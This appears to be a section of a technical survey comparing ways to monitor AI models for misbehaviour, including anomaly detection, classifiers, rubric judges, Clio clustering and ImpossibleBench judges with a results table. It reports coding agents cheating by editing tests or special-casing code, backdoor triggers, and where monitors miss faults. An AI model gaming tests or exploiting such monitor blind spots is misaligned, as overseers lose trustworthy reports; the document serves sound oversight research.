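Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002), in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, wrote a description of the normal steps in handling network traffic and had a program learn how often each step occurred. The program had no rule about attackers sending messages to many addresses to find out which are in use, but it could detect this because messages to unused addresses caused a burst of timeouts. On a standard set of test data, the system caught all the attacks it was designed to cover and raised 5.5 false alarms a day, although other researchers had questioned how realistic the data were.

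Something similar might work for coding agents. A developer could write down the usual steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, and have a program learn how often one follows another. An agent that began finishing tasks without running the tests would stand out, but a strange metaphor in its report would not, because the program tracks only the listed steps.

Trained classifiers are more flexible than hard rules, but they depend on their training examples. *Position: Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other.

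Training on labelled examples can still help detect somewhat unfamiliar faults. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an unsupervised method with trained classifiers on attacks that use hidden triggers. Both approaches used the same measurements of how a model's activity changed from one layer to the next. On average, 9.4% of attacks succeeded against the unsupervised method and 5.6% against the best classifier, even though each classifier was tested on an attack left out of its training. All the attacks involved triggers, so the result provides little evidence about completely different kinds of faults. The researchers also note that a company using someone else's compromised model wouldn't have examples of the trigger to train on.

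Judge models with rubrics can recognise a known fault in many wordings, but they struggle when a response doesn't fit the categories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used a judge to sort a model's answers to fixed questions about topics such as its self-interest. In a sample of 60 answers, the judge agreed with reviewers 96% of the time when the answer took a clear position on the model's own behaviour. It did badly when the model had misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of its own. Such misunderstandings could be the kind of new fault that a monitor should report.

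Categories can also overlap. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, where judges might disagree on whether an answer complies, disavows the reply or tries to redirect the user. Earlier research on this sort of task found only moderate agreement between human reviewers, with kappa between 0.49 and 0.54, and even less between people and judge models. The researchers based the rubric on patterns in current models' answers, so they expect it to need updating for future models.

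The wording of a rubric may also influence the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a simple program to predict judges' verdicts on medical answers from the words of the rubric alone, and it did better than always guessing the most common verdict. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so this isn't necessarily a bias. An operator could check for bias by rewording a criterion without changing its meaning and seeing whether the verdicts change.

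### Where Clio and Anthropic's classifiers disagreed

Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's results with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers on a random sample of Claude conversations. For each cluster, they compared Clio's average concern score, assigned by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

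The disagreements were more useful than the overall figure. In some clusters, the classifiers had flagged many conversations that Claude rated harmless, including requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs caused false alarms because they contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track or target someone. The game statistics are full of weapons, attacks and damage, which may have caused false alarms in a similar way.

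In other clusters, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules also banned. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

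Clustering made these errors visible by grouping them under a label. A reviewer who saw one flagged CV might have dismissed it as a fluke, but a cluster of them suggests a flaw in the classifier that Anthropic can correct.

The comparison treats Claude's score as correct, but that score is itself a specification-based check. If Claude and the classifiers both rated a harmful kind of conversation as harmless, its cluster would show agreement. Averages can also hide errors. Suppose 10 of the 100 conversations in a cluster are harmful, and the classifiers flag 10 harmless ones instead. The share of flagged conversations would look about right, even though the classifiers were wrong about 20 of them.

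### Turning a discovery into a rule

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that the company's evaluations missed. OpenAI said it had built new evaluations from these failures, and that no fixed set of evaluations could anticipate every behaviour.

The simplest way to reuse a discovery is to write a hard rule. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues counted every edit to a test file as cheating, and this rule matched 297 actions. It left out other forms of cheating, such as adding code for special cases, because the researchers couldn't define these reliably as a hard rule. It was also safe only because every task in that group was impossible. In ordinary programming, people often have good reasons to edit a test.

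A judge model can handle less precise descriptions, so Zhong and colleagues also tried adding discoveries to the prompt they had used to test four judges on ImpossibleBench. They added six examples, which they had picked from Hodoscope's clusters in under ten minutes. Most showed program code that treated particular cases specially, and two showed edits to the tests' expected results. Comments explained why several examples counted as cheating, and the prompt said the list was not exhaustive.

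| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, without examples | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples raised the AUC of the two weaker judges. They may have supplied information that GPT-4o-mini lacked about what cheating in code looks like. But GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

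GPT-5.4-mini did considerably worse with the examples. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored the model, so that it looked for the listed patterns and relied less on its own broader reasoning. Six examples could add little to a judge that already recognised most cheating, and they could make it less able to detect kinds of cheating they didn't cover.

The examples may also have made the judge too suspicious of honest work. One shows an agent broadening the code that recognises simulated objects, with a comment calling it another case of special treatment for tests. An honest programmer might make a similar change. Excess suspicion could explain why the detection rate fell by 28 percentage points while the AUC fell by only 0.04. If a few more honest runs got high scores, keeping false alarms to 5% would require a higher threshold. Some cheating would then score below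 the threshold and be missed, but the AUC would change much less.

The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right. Zhong and colleagues didn't vary the number or choice of examples, and they describe the experiment as a demonstration. To tell the explanations apart, they would need to check whether GPT-5.4-mini missed the kinds of cheating absent from the list, which would support anchoring, or gave honest runs higher scores. The examples and the test also came from the same benchmark, which should have favoured the new prompt. On a different benchmark, the examples might help even less.

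With a strong judge, it may be safer to leave the general prompt alone and put each discovery into a separate check. If the general judge and the new check each wrongly flag 2.5% of honest runs, together they flag at most 5%. The general judge can still detect other faults, although it will miss more of them because of the stricter threshold. Each further check needs a share of the same 5% allowance, and when faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. An operator should therefore test a new check on labelled transcripts before adding it, and remove it if a later model no longer has the fault.

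### The methods side by side

The costs below come from the studies already described, where those studies published figures. These costs exclude reviewers' time, which may well be the largest expense for the unsupervised methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches best | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering conversations | A large sample of transcripts | Common patterns with similar summaries | Rare or scattered behaviour, and details that the summaries omit | About $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices |
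| Comparing groups | At least two groups of transcripts | Habits that are more common in one group | Habits that all the groups share, and single events | About $35 for 11,855 agent actions |
| Outlier scores | A clean collection of normal examples | Single responses or runs unlike the normal ones | Faults that look ordinary | Little computing, but new normal examples after each change |
| Judge with an open question | Transcripts and a capable model | Oddities that the judge can recognise and explain | Faults that the judge considers routine | At least one model reading per transcript |
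| Users' reactions | Conversations in which users reply | Failures that users notice and dislike | Faults that users enjoy or can't see | A model reading per conversation |
| Canary prompts | Access to the service and earlier answers | Changes since the earlier answers | Older faults, and behaviour that the prompts don't bring out | $0.14 to $2.20 a year for hourly one-token checks |
| Replaying conversations | Stored conversations and both versions of the model | Changes in a new version before release | Faults in both versions, very rare faults, and many that need several turns | A new answer for every conversation, plus judging |
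| Hard rule | An exact description of the fault | Every matching case, including the first | The same fault in another form, and anything unlisted | Almost nothing to run, but staff time to write and update |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples | Cases similar to the examples | Unfamiliar faults, with false alarms on harmless lookalikes | Labelling and retraining |
| Judge with a rubric | Written criteria and a capable model | Known faults in varied wording | Faults outside the criteria, and responses that fit no category | A model reading per transcript, plus checks against human labels |
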